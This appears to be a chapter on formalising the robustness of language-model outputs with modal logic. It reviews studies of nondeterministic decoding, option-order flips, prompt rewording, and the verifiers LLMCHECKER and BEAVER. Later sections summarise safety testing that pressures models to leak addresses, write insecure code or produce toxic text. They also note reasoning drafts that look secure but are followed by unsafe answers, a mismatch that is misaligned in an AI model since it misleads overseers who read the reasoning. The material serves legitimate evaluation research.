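The modal language can allow for this with a broader behaviour, p_shining ∨ p_bright. If the model chooses one of the two words at every synonymous prompt, □(p_shining ∨ p_bright) is true even if neither word is robust by itself. Someone still has to decide which words are interchangeable, and that depends on the prompt. "Bright" can replace "shining" after "The sun is", but hardly after "The shoes he polished are".

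### The same prompt, a different word

The logic also assumes that an atom is either true or false at each state, but in practice the same greedy model can continue the same prompt differently on different runs.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The result is 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step. If the computer subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. A server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. A user who sends the same prompt twice may get different answers because the server was busier the second time.

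The lab, an AI company, requested 1,000 greedy completions of one prompt from a large model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different texts, according to *The Unseen Variable*, an article about its work. When the lab made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 were identical, but the change made the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for the lab's own version.

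Rounding can change the chosen token only if two tokens have almost the same score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. For one model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. More precise arithmetic eliminated the variation.

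Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two common 16-bit number formats on the same hardware. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical outputs, but 49% to 100% of outputs differed between formats, depending on the model and task. In tests on one small model, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001 where outputs diverged and about 5.9 at comparable points in outputs that agreed.

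The framework can handle this if a state consists of a prompt together with the hardware, the number format and the batch size. Hornischer allows states to include more than the input. If we count two states as similar when they have the same prompt, □p_shining means that the model outputs "shining" on every setup. Near ties make this false, but we can again limit the guarantee to confident answers, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen did for images. For instance, if rounding never changes a score by more than 0.1 and the top two tokens are more than 0.2 apart, the model picks the same token on every setup.

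In these experiments, a changed word did not always change the result. On programming tasks, one of the models that Du and colleagues tested wrote exactly the same text in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but its two programs both passed or both failed the tests 97.6% of the time. On mathematics problems, the same model's final answer switched between right and wrong for 19% of the prompts.

Such accidents are less likely in short answers. The gap between the top two scores was below 0.001 at about 1% of steps. If these near ties occur independently, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one, compared with 1% for a one-token answer.

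### Multiple-choice questions

The framework fits best when the model chooses from a few given answers. Suppose the question is which planet is closest to the sun, and the options are A) Venus, B) Mercury, C) Mars and D) Earth. A tester can reorder the options without changing the question.

The atoms have to describe the content of the answer, not its letter. If p_B means "the model outputs B", then □p_B is true of a model that always outputs B, but false of a model that always answers correctly, because its output changes when Mercury is listed under a different letter. With the atom p_Mercury, "the model's answer is Mercury", □p_Mercury is true of the model that answers correctly and false of the one that always outputs B.

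Two prompts are similar if they contain the same question and the same options in any order. As with loan applicants, the prompts fall into separate clusters. Each question with four options has a cluster of 24 prompts, and triviality means only that the order of the options makes no difference. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a tester can check □p_Mercury by asking the question in all 24 orders, whereas the check for images required a certificate or a verifier.

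Yes-or-no questions are simpler still, with only two answers and few ways to order them. But a language model can always write something else, such as "It depends", whereas a digit classifier has to output a digit.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested four models on 1,140 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 1,172 school science questions from ARC-Challenge. They rotated the options, so a question with four options appeared in four orders, and counted a flip if the model did not choose the same content every time.

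| Model | MMLU: correct | MMLU: flips | ARC: correct | ARC: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

None of the models is globally robust, since a single flip rules that out. The flip rates measure how far they fall short. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer in all four tested orders for about 80% of the MMLU questions. This share could only stay the same or fall if all 24 orders were tested.

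Some flips, however, are not the model's fault. Hosted models can answer identical prompts differently, and Hanna and Feng repeated only a small part of their tests to check for this. They also found that 78 of the MMLU questions had an option like "all of the above". Moving such an option to the top of the list changes the question, because nothing is above it. Even if all 78 flipped, they would account for only 6.8 percentage points, about a third of the flips for GPT-4.1 mini. All four models are small, so the largest current models may do better.

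Asking for reasoning before the answer reduced GPT-4.1 mini's flips on MMLU to about 13% and raised its accuracy to 89%. Llama-3.1-8B also became more accurate, and its accuracy became much more even across the four positions of the correct answer, but it still flipped on 53% of questions. A model can therefore have almost no overall preference for a position and still change its answer to half the questions when the options move.

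One method Hanna and Feng tested eliminates flips. The model first answers without seeing the options, and a fixed procedure then picks the option most similar to that answer. The order of the options cannot affect the choice, so every choice is robust. But GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82% to 47%, partly because the procedure could not match some answers to any option. The low flip rate alone would therefore be misleading.

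Changing the model itself can reduce the effect of option order with smaller drawbacks. Hanna and Feng cite a 2024 method by Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues that alters how a model processes the options so that their order cannot affect its output, with almost no change in accuracy. *Maya a1* (2026) describes a model that selects an option directly instead of writing text. The model changed its answer on 25.8% of realistic questions when only the order of the options changed. Further training on examples with shuffled options reduced this to 7.2%, and further training with a layout that presents the options in parallel reduced it to 0.5%.

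### Rewording and rigid scoring

Rewording is harder to assess than reordering because a new wording can affect both the model's answer and how a scoring program reads it. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) treats sensitivity to slight rewording as a real weakness of the models and provides a dataset for predicting which versions of a prompt will work. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the effect comes from the scoring.

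They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format, such as by numbering the options instead of lettering them. For multiple-choice questions, the usual rigid method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without reading the model's answer. If a template leads the model to begin with "The answer is", the probability of a letter as the first token may be a poor predictor of what the model goes on to choose.

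With this method, the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2, on ARC-Challenge ranged across the templates from 25%, no better than guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model judged whether the answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to about half a percentage point. Human readers gave largely the same verdicts as the second model. Scoring by fixed rules also gave stable results on mathematics problems, where the rules allowed for different ways of writing the same expression.

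In modal terms, the two methods use different atoms. One describes which option has the highest probability, and the other which option the model's written answer selects. Even with the same prompts and similarity relation, one behaviour can be robust while the other is not. The second atom is the relevant one for someone who uses the written answers, so Hua and colleagues are right that the rigid method greatly exaggerates the problem.

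A stable average is still much weaker than robustness. Suppose a test has 12 questions and each of the 12 templates makes the model miss a different one. The model's accuracy is always 11 out of 12, with a standard deviation of zero, but no question gets a correct answer under every template.

The human readers' results show this difference. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. They emphasise that the marks were the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall. But Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others for 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 48% of the questions from GPQA, a much harder science test. These figures do not depend on rigid scoring, and they leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would also violate global robustness.

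Rigid scoring does not explain Hanna and Feng's results either, because they translated each choice back into its content and calculated flips only from answers they could read.

It is easier to say which changes preserve meaning in computer programs, since changes such as renaming a variable do not affect what a program does. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) asked models to write formal descriptions of programs and used a verifier to check them. Depending on the model, models failed with 27% to 39% of the rewritten versions of programs they had originally described successfully. But the models chose their tokens partly at random, so some of these failures might also have occurred if the researchers had repeated the original prompt.

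### From one word to a passage

Under greedy choice on a fixed setup, each text has only one continuation, so a single run shows what the model will write. If the program instead draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, a prompt can have many continuations. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, a program that calculates the probability that the continuation has a given property.

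It treats text generation as a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here a state is the whole text so far, and each move adds a token.

Gross and colleagues describe these chains in a temporal logic, a modal logic whose operators concern later states instead of similar ones. Fφ means φ is true at some point in a run, and Gφ means φ is true at every point. Adding a probability gives formulas such as P≤0.01(F male), which means the chance of reaching a text that leans towards male terms is at most 1%. A separate program, such as a counter of gendered words, checks whether a text has this property.

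With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² ways to add five tokens. LLMCHECKER therefore keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, taking them in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has k tokens. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state, where the run ends. This works because models usually concentrate their probability on a few tokens. For the Gemma models, the three most likely tokens together accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average.

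Suppose α is 0.8 and we want to know how likely a male pronoun is within two tokens.

| Text so far | Tokens kept | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| The player won because | he 50%, she 20%, of 15% | 15% |
| The player won because of | his 40%, her 25%, a 20% | 15% |
| The player won because she | was 60%, had 25% | 15% |

A run reaches a male pronoun through "he", with probability 0.50, or through "of his", with probability 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06, for a total of 56%. The runs that end in the terminal state before reaching a male pronoun have a total probability of 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.15, or about 20%. The chain doesn't include how these texts would continue, so the true probability may be anywhere from 56% to about 76%.

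Gross and colleagues used this prompt with α = 0.8, k = 15 and five new tokens. The table gives the results for four models.

| Model | Leans male | Leans female | States in the chain for "leans male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.20% | 0.01% | 16,913 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.03% | 0.00% | 188,108 |
| Genstruct-7B | 2.24% | 0.11% | 28,528 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.65% | 0.30% | 255,085 |

All four models lean towards male terms within the pruned chains. But if each step keeps only 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so up to 67% may be missing, or more where the limit of 15 tokens is reached before 80%. This is far more than any difference in the table, so the results do not prove that the full models lean the same way. Keeping more tokens would quickly increase the computing time, and building and checking the chain for Mistral-7B already took more than 13 hours.

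A smaller test on Gemma-2B, with α = 0.9 and two new tokens, compared limits of 9 and 32,000 tokens. The higher limit increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and the probability of male-leaning text from 0.4% to 0.5%. The difference is small in absolute terms, but the lower limit missed about a fifth of the probability found with the higher one.

They then replaced "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock", with α = 0.95, k = 9 and three new tokens. "Athlete" and "champ" led to considerably higher probabilities of male-leaning text than "contestant" and "jock", and the size of the effect varied between models. Gross and colleagues say that their method measures such differences exactly, which holds only for the pruned chains. Three steps at 95% keep only about 86% of the probability, and the limit of nine tokens can reduce this further. The missing 14% could reverse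 the ranking of the words if their probabilities are as low as those in the table. The words are also not exact synonyms (a champ has usually won before), so some differences may be justified.

The test combines temporal modal operators, which describe a prompt's possible continuations, with □, which compares the prompt with similar ones. If b abbreviates P≤0.01(F male), then b → □b means that if a prompt stays within the 1% limit, so does every synonymous prompt. Hornischer's language has no temporal operators, but b can be treated as an atom, and his definitions and theorems then apply to it as they do to a label. Whether b is true at a prompt cannot be determined from a single run of the model, because b describes the whole distribution of continuations.

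After pruning, the calculated probability of a property is a lower bound if the terminal state does not count as having that property. For the prompt "Lolita, light of my life,", the opening of Nabokov's novel, LLMCHECKER calculated a 33% probability that Gemma-7B would continue with text very similar to the original. Including the pruned runs could only increase this figure, so it is good evidence of copying. It is much harder to show that a model never copies, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Unless LLMCHECKER keeps the entire vocabulary at every step, some continuations remain unchecked.

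## A language model's free-text answers

A language model that samples each token at random can answer the same prompt in many ways, so a single answer doesn't show how it usually behaves. In Hornischer's example, a model is given the prompt "Tell me an interesting fact about Paris" and replies that Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower. The reply mentions Paris, but someone who relies on the model wants to know whether it would mention Paris again. To express that in the logic, Hornischer changes both the states and the meaning of □.

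### A prompt paired with an answer

A state is now a pair (x, y) of a prompt x and a complete answer y. The atom p is true at (x, y) if y contains the word "Paris". The model and its sampling method together assign a probability to each possible answer to x. □p is true at (x, y) if a new answer sampled for x would contain "Paris" with probability above τ.

This is the probabilistic reading, with probabilities that come from the model. Anyone can estimate them by sending the same prompt repeatedly. For images, the probabilities depended on a disputed notion of similarity, and someone had to choose the width of the bell curve around each image.

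Suppose τ is 0.8 and the model has only three possible answers to the prompt:

| Answer | Probability | p | □p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower. | 60% | true | true |
| The Louvre in Paris was once a fortress. | 37% | true | true |
| Old quarries run beneath the city. | 3% | false | true |

The answers that contain "Paris" have a total probability of 97%, so □p is true in every row. The answer in the last row doesn't contain "Paris", so p is false there. That makes □p → p false in that row, and Factivity fails.

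As before, two weaker principles, □φ → ◇φ and □◇φ → ◇φ, can replace Factivity in the no-go theorem. The first holds here because τ is at least one half.

Hornischer's condition for the second principle was that every state assigns itself a probability of at least 1 − τ. Free-text answers rarely meet this condition, because even the most likely answer of several sentences has a tiny probability. The principle still holds because the probabilities depend only on the prompt. This makes ◇φ true either at every answer to a given prompt or at none. If ◇φ has a probability above τ, it is true at some answer, and therefore at all of them.

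For the same reason, □φ implies □□φ. If a property is robust for one answer to a prompt, it is robust for every answer to that prompt, whereas an image can have a robust label while a similar image does not.

### Rewording the prompt

In this example, □ ranges over different answers to a fixed prompt. At "Tell me an interesting fact about Paris", it does not count answers to "What's something interesting about Paris?", so □p can be true at one prompt and false at the other. When Hornischer introduced language models with the prompt "The sun is", □ instead ranged over synonymous prompts. The modal language needs two operators to describe both kinds of variation.

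Let [R]φ be true at (x, y) if φ is true at every pair (x′, y′), where x′ is x or a rewording of x, and y′ is any possible answer to x′. Then [R]□p means that, however someone words the request, a fresh answer mentions Paris with probability above τ.

The order of the operators matters. The formula □[R]p would require every possible answer to every rewording to mention Paris. An ordinary language model can't meet this requirement, because it gives every token a probability above zero, so some possible answer always omits Paris.

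Suppose the prompt has five wordings, including the original, and τ is 0.8:

| Wording | Probability of p | □p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | true |
| 2 | 0.93 | true |
| 3 | 0.91 | true |
| 4 | 0.90 | true |
| 5 | 0.55 | false |

[R]□p is false at all five wordings, because □p is false at the last. A user who chooses that wording gets an answer with p only slightly more than half the time. A single operator that drew a wording at random and then an answer would still count p as robust, because the average probability is 0.848.

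The average is a sensible measure for a company that wants to know what share of its answers are good, provided its users choose the five wordings equally often. It's a poor basis for a promise to an individual user, and a worse one if an attacker can pick the wording.

### Claims about a kind of prompt

Global robustness, p → □p, worked well for labels but makes little sense for free text. Suppose a user asks for an interesting fact about Lyon, and the model has a 3% chance of mentioning Paris, for example by saying how long the train between the two cities takes. Let p be "the answer mentions Paris". When the model does mention Paris, p is true but □p is false, so p isn't globally robust, even though mentioning Paris isn't a mistake.

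A model can avoid such cases only if, for every prompt, p is either impossible or has a probability above τ. But every prompt has some possible answer that mentions Paris. For p to be globally robust with a τ of 0.8, the model would have to mention Paris in more than 80% of its answers to every prompt, even when someone asks it to add 2 and 2. This makes p trivial even without the other principles of the no-go theorem. Programs that discard very unlikely tokens can make some answers impossible, but an answer with a probability of 3% will often remain possible.

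A user wants to know whether the model mentions Paris when asked about Paris. Let q be true at (x, y) if x asks for a fact about Paris. If q → □p is true at every state, then every such request leads, with probability above τ, to an answer that mentions Paris. This condition implies nothing about requests for facts about Lyon. Neither triviality theorem applies to it, just as neither applies to the guarantee for confident answers about digits.

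If rewording a request never changes whether q is true, this global claim also covers rewordings. Every rewording of a request about Paris is also about Paris, so [R]□p is true wherever q is. The operator [R] is then needed only for claims about a particular prompt.

The atom q describes the input, whereas Hornischer's atoms describe what the model does. Someone has to define q, and careless definitions produce absurd requirements. For example, the prompt "Tell me a fact about Paris without naming the city" asks for a fact about Paris, but a good answer to it makes p false.

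### Properties that are robust only separately

Suppose the same prompt has three possible answers, which differ in whether they mention the Eiffel Tower (t) and the year 1889 (d):

| Answer | Probability | t | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower in Paris opened in 1889. | 0.4 | true | true |
| Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower. | 0.3 | true | false |
| Paris hosted a world's fair in 1889. | 0.3 | false | true |

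Each property has probability 0.7, but the two occur together with probability only 0.4. If τ is 0.6, □t and □d are true but □(t ∧ d) is false. As with digit labels, two properties can each be robust when their conjunction is not.

The same answers violate a law of most modal logics, □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), which lets one reason from robust premises to a robust conclusion. The law fails when φ is t and ψ is t ∧ d. The sentence t → (t ∧ d) is true of the answers that mention both or only the year, which have a total probability of 0.7. So the conditional and t are both robust, but t ∧ d is not. Hornischer uses a similar example to prove that the law does not hold in general on his probabilistic reading.

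Checking requirements one at a time doesn't establish how likely an answer is to meet all of them. If an answer has a 95% probability of meeting each of five requirements, the probability that it meets all five could be as low as 75%. That probability can be measured directly by treating "the answer meets all five requirements" as one property.

Hornischer suggests adapting the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief. The theory requires, roughly, that a high probability stay high when one learns something else relevant. In the example, t would no longer count as robust, because if we learn that the answer mentions 1889, the probability of t falls from 0.7 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, which is below τ. The same happens to d if we learn that the answer mentions the tower.

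Such stable properties do combine, but free text has very few of them. If any information counts as relevant, we might learn that the answer is either one particular sentence with property t or some answer without t. Property t then remains more likely than not only if that sentence is more probable than all the answers without t together. Hardly any property meets this condition when a model can phrase the same fact in thousands of ways. The theory would therefore have to treat answers with the same meaning as one answer.

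### Strings, meanings and judges

A digit classifier outputs one of ten labels, so the label shows whether p2 is true. Free text requires a separate procedure to decide whether an answer has a property. For "mentions Paris", a program can search for the word. This is fast and always gives the same result, but it misses "the French capital", and a search that ignores capitalization also finds "paris" in "comparison".

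#### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy is a measure of how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. A program draws several answers to a prompt and uses a language model to judge, for each pair, whether each answer follows from the other. Answers that follow from each other form a group. If the groups have probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, the entropy is

−(P₁ ln P₁ + P₂ ln P₂ + …),

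which is zero if all answers mean the same and grows as the probability spreads over more groups.

Low entropy guarantees a robust meaning. The most likely group has a probability of at least e^(−H), where H is the entropy. If τ is 0.8, an entropy below about 0.22 guarantees that one group has a probability above τ. A group can also exceed τ when the entropy is higher. For example, two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.33.

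Grouping answers by meaning works best for questions with one short answer. "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower" follows from "The Eiffel Tower in Paris opened in 1889", but the second doesn't follow from the first, so they belong to different groups. A request for an interesting fact may produce almost as many groups as answers, even if nearly all the answers mention Paris. Semantic entropy measures whether the whole meaning stays the same, while □p concerns a single property. Semantic entropy also doesn't measure correctness, since a model that always makes the same mistake has an entropy of zero.

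#### How a judge's mistakes affect the result

Researchers often use a second language model to judge properties like politeness or accuracy. Hua and colleagues found that such a judge largely agreed with human readers, but this finding was for exam questions, where the judge only had to decide whether the answer was correct.

Suppose the property has a true probability P. The judge misses it in a fraction m of the answers that have it, and wrongly reports it in a fraction f of those that don't. The measured probability is then

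P(1 − m) + (1 − P)f.

If both error rates are 5% and P is 0.82, the measured value is 0.788. With a τ of 0.8, the property is robust but fails the test. With a τ of 0.95, no model can pass, because the measured value would be exactly 0.95 even for a model that always shows the property.

The judge's mistakes matter even more when the behaviour is rare. If the model insults the user in 0.1% of its answers, and the judge misses 5% of insults and wrongly flags 1% of polite answers as insults, the measured rate would be about 1.1%, more than ten times the true rate.

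If m and f are known, one can solve the formula for P, assuming that the mistakes are spread evenly over the answers. That assumption may be far from true, because models repeat themselves. If 30% of the answers are the same sentence and the judge misreads it, the result is off by 30 percentage points, however many answers one collects.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) requires only that an oracle read the complete answer and always give the same answer the same verdict. Its oracles include a check for addresses from a fixed list, a set of rules for spotting insecure code, and a small classifier that scores text for toxicity. A language model can also serve as an oracle if it runs without randomness. Its verdicts are then repeatable, including any mistaken ones.

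To test how much the toxicity classifier's strictness matters, they raised its cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 in an earlier version of their experiments, so that it reported fewer answers as toxic. The number of prompts that failed the test fell from 251 to 227 out of 318 for Gemma-3-12B and from 243 to 201 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-4B it was zero at every cut-off. The models ranked in the same order at 0.4 and 0.8, but the choice of cut-off changed the result for up to 13% of the prompts. The experiment does not show how often the classifier is wrong at any of these cut-offs.

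### Asking the model again

The simplest way to test □p is to send the same prompt many times and count the answers that satisfy p. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns the count into a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. If 20 out of 20 answers mention Paris, the probability is at least 83% with 95% confidence, which is enough for a τ of 0.8. If only 19 do, the lower limit falls to 75% and the test is inconclusive.

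Sampling answers needs no access to the model's internal workings and works for answers of any length, but it can miss rare behaviour. If none of 1,000 sampled answers contains an insult, the true rate could still be almost 0.4%. At that rate, a company that sends out a million answers a day could send thousands of insults daily.

### How BEAVER bounds a probability

BEAVER, the program by Wadhwa and colleagues, calculates limits without random sampling. Like LLMCHECKER, it follows the possible continuations token by token and multiplies the token probabilities along each path. This produces a tree of partial answers, starting with the empty answer. Each run of the model on a partial answer adds the possible next tokens to the tree, including one that ends the text.

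At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable partial or complete answer that it hasn't processed yet. If the answer is partial, BEAVER runs the model to find its continuations. If it is complete, the oracle checks whether it has the property. The lower limit is the total probability of the complete answers found to have the property, and the upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of those found not to have it. The difference between the limits is the probability that is still undecided.

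Suppose the prompt is "Which city is home to the Eiffel Tower?" and the property is again that the answer contains "Paris". Each step adds a word or a short phrase, which keeps the tree small.

| Step | What BEAVER takes | Probability | What happens | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty answer | 1.00 | continues as "Paris" (0.70), "The French capital" (0.20) or "In" (0.10) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
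| 2 | "Paris" | 0.70 | ends (0.56) or continues with "France" (0.14) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | "Paris", complete | 0.56 | has the property | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 4 | "The French capital" | 0.20 | ends (0.18) or continues with "Paris" (0.02) | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 5 | "The French capital", complete | 0.18 | lacks the property | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 6 | "Paris, France" | 0.14 | ends (0.13) or continues (0.01) | 0.56 | 0.82 |
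| 7 | "Paris, France", complete | 0.13 | has the property | 0.69 | 0.82 |

If the user sets a tolerance of 0.1, BEAVER stops here, because no remaining item has a probability above 0.1. The true probability lies between 0.69 and 0.82, so □p is true for a τ of 0.6, false for 0.9, and undecided for 0.8.

The example also shows how much the result depends on the oracle. "The French capital" is a correct answer, and if the oracle accepted it, the limits would rise to 0.87 and 1. The property would then also be robust for τ = 0.8.

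The limits are correct at every step, so one can stop BEAVER at any time. BEAVER also discards the least likely continuations and counts them all as having the property, which can raise the upper limit but never makes it wrong.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program that expands one partial answer at a time can reach a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model than BEAVER. BEAVER always expands the most probable partial answer next. Because a continuation is never more probable than the text it continues, BEAVER expands exactly the partial answers above the tolerance, which any such program has to expand.

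However, the tolerance limits each undecided item separately, not the width of the final range. Many small items can add up, as the three remaining ones do to 0.13 in the example. In the experiments on insecure code with Qwen3-4B, a tolerance of 0.001 left an average range of about 0.25.

### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In three tasks, they combined ordinary test requests with instructions that pressured the model to reveal email addresses from a known collection, write insecure code or write toxic text. They set τ at 0.9, so a prompt fails if the model has more than a 10% chance of misbehaving. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 300, that fail, pass or remain undecided.

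| Model | Addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

If p means that the answer is free of the undesired behaviour, □p is true where a prompt passes and false where it fails. No model is robust at all 300 prompts in any task. A model's robustness in one task is a poor guide to its robustness in another. For example, Qwen3-4B has the fewest failures on toxic text but about as many as most other models on insecure code.

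BEAVER settles most prompts in the address task because an address is short and the model has few plausible candidates. Code and prose can continue in many ways, and a third to a half of the code prompts remain undecided. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of model runs per prompt from about 220 to more than 6,000.

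#### The comparison with sampling

Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER identifies up to 7.6 times as many unsafe prompts as a sampling-based method. For Gemma-3-12B on toxic text, it found 281 unsafe prompts, compared with 52 for the sampling method, and ran the model about a quarter as many times.

The sampling method in this comparison is unusually conservative. It adds up the probabilities of the different answers it has drawn and ignores how often a property occurs in the sample. Gemma-3-12B wrote toxic text in at least 68% of its answers on average, and counting toxic answers detects this quickly. If three out of five answers are toxic, the Clopper–Pearson interval puts the probability above 14% with 95% confidence. Five answers of at most 32 tokens take no more than 160 runs of the model, while BEAVER took about 595 per prompt.

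Limits found by counting carry a 5% chance of being wrong, so a test of 300 prompts may well give a few mistaken verdicts. BEAVER's limits don't carry that risk, but its verdicts can still change between runs. Two identical runs disagreed on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts because the server returned slightly different probabilities each time, much as rounding changed the outputs of greedy models.

#### The method for drawing tokens

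Whether □p is true also depends on how the program draws tokens. The results in the previous table use the model's own probabilities, but many programs make likely tokens more likely and discard unlikely ones. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the tests of Qwen3-4B with several such settings. The table shows one of them, along with greedy choice. The counts are again for fail, pass and undecided.

| How tokens are drawn | Insecure code | Toxic text |
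|---|---|---|
| the model's own probabilities | 103 / 53 / 144 | 52 / 144 / 104 |
| only the likeliest tokens, with sharpened probabilities | 102 / 189 / 9 | 45 / 234 / 21 |
| greedy choice | 85 / 215 / 0 | 31 / 269 / 0 |

Under greedy choice, each prompt has only one answer, which either has the property or doesn't, so no prompt is undecided. Factivity also holds again for the answers the model can give. But someone who downloads the model can change the settings, and a prompt that passes under greedy choice may fail when tokens are drawn at random. Anyone who claims robustness therefore has to specify the settings. Hornischer's definition allows for this because the probabilities depend partly on how tokens are drawn.

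### Longer answers and hidden reasoning

The answers in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, or 16 for addresses. Length matters because each additional token lowers an answer's probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 32-token answer has a probability of about 3%, but a 200-token answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. No complete answer of that length would have a probability above BEAVER's tolerance.

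BEAVER can check some properties before an answer is finished. Once an answer contains a forbidden word, nothing that follows can remove it, so BEAVER can count every continuation as a failure. It can't judge accuracy this way, since a model may write that the capital of France is Lyon and then correct itself. An insult may also come in the last sentence, so BEAVER has to follow a long answer to the end to show that it stays polite.

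Refusals illustrate the difficulty. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, drawing 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts and using BEAVER to bound the probabilities of the answer that follows. In the test for toxic text, 301 of the 500 pieces of reasoning from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking contained a decision to refuse. BEAVER could prove only one of the answers that followed safe and nine unsafe. A human reader would see polite refusals as one kind of answer, but a model can word them in thousands of ways, and each wording is a separate branch of the tree that is too improbable to examine.

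Reasoning also complicates the definition of □. BEAVER holds the reasoning fixed and varies only the final answer, but a user who asks again gets new reasoning too. Suppose that half the time the model generates reasoning that always leads to an answer mentioning Paris, and the rest of the time it generates reasoning that never does. Once the reasoning is fixed, we can predict with certainty whether the answer will mention Paris, but a user who asks again has only a 50% chance of getting an answer that does.

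In tests of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, nine of the ten prompts about code and seven of the ten about toxic text failed after some pieces of reasoning and passed after others. Covering a prompt as a whole requires sampling the reasoning, so the guarantee becomes partly statistical.

The researchers also compared the reasoning with the answer. On code, some drafts in the reasoning were secure by the oracle's rules but were followed by a provably unsafe answer. This was true of 22% of the DeepSeek model's secure drafts and 49% of the Qwen model's. In the cases that the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, so the mismatch was not a change of approach. Even so, someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

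### Bounds from one side

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree for harmful answers to a fixed prompt. Their method gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm, so if p means "harmless", it can show that □p is false but never that □p is true.

The program steers its search toward harmful text instead of following the most probable text. The researchers first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt. They record the model's internal activity for each answer as a list of numbers, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction that tends to go with harmful text. The program then expands the partial answers that are both probable and far along this direction. When the oracle classifies a partial answer as harmful, the program adds its probability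 to the lower limit.

If the direction is misleading, the program only finds less harm than it could have. The limit stays correct as long as harm is permanent, as it is when harm is defined by a list of forbidden terms. Such a list is a crude definition because an answer that uses a listed term counts as harmful even if its information is wrong.

In their experiments with about 1,000 tokens of output per test, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, so its lower limit on the probability of one was zero. The tree search nearly always produced a positive limit, ranging from about one in a million down to 10⁻³⁴. A probability of one in a million matters for a service with millions of users, but 10⁻³⁴ is too small to matter in practice.

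Unsurprisingly, an unrestricted model can give some harmful answer. The experiments show slightly more, because harmful answers remained possible even when only the 10 or 20 most probable tokens were allowed at each step. But sampling could rule out only probabilities above about 4% to 28%, depending on the test, which leaves a very large gap between the two limits.

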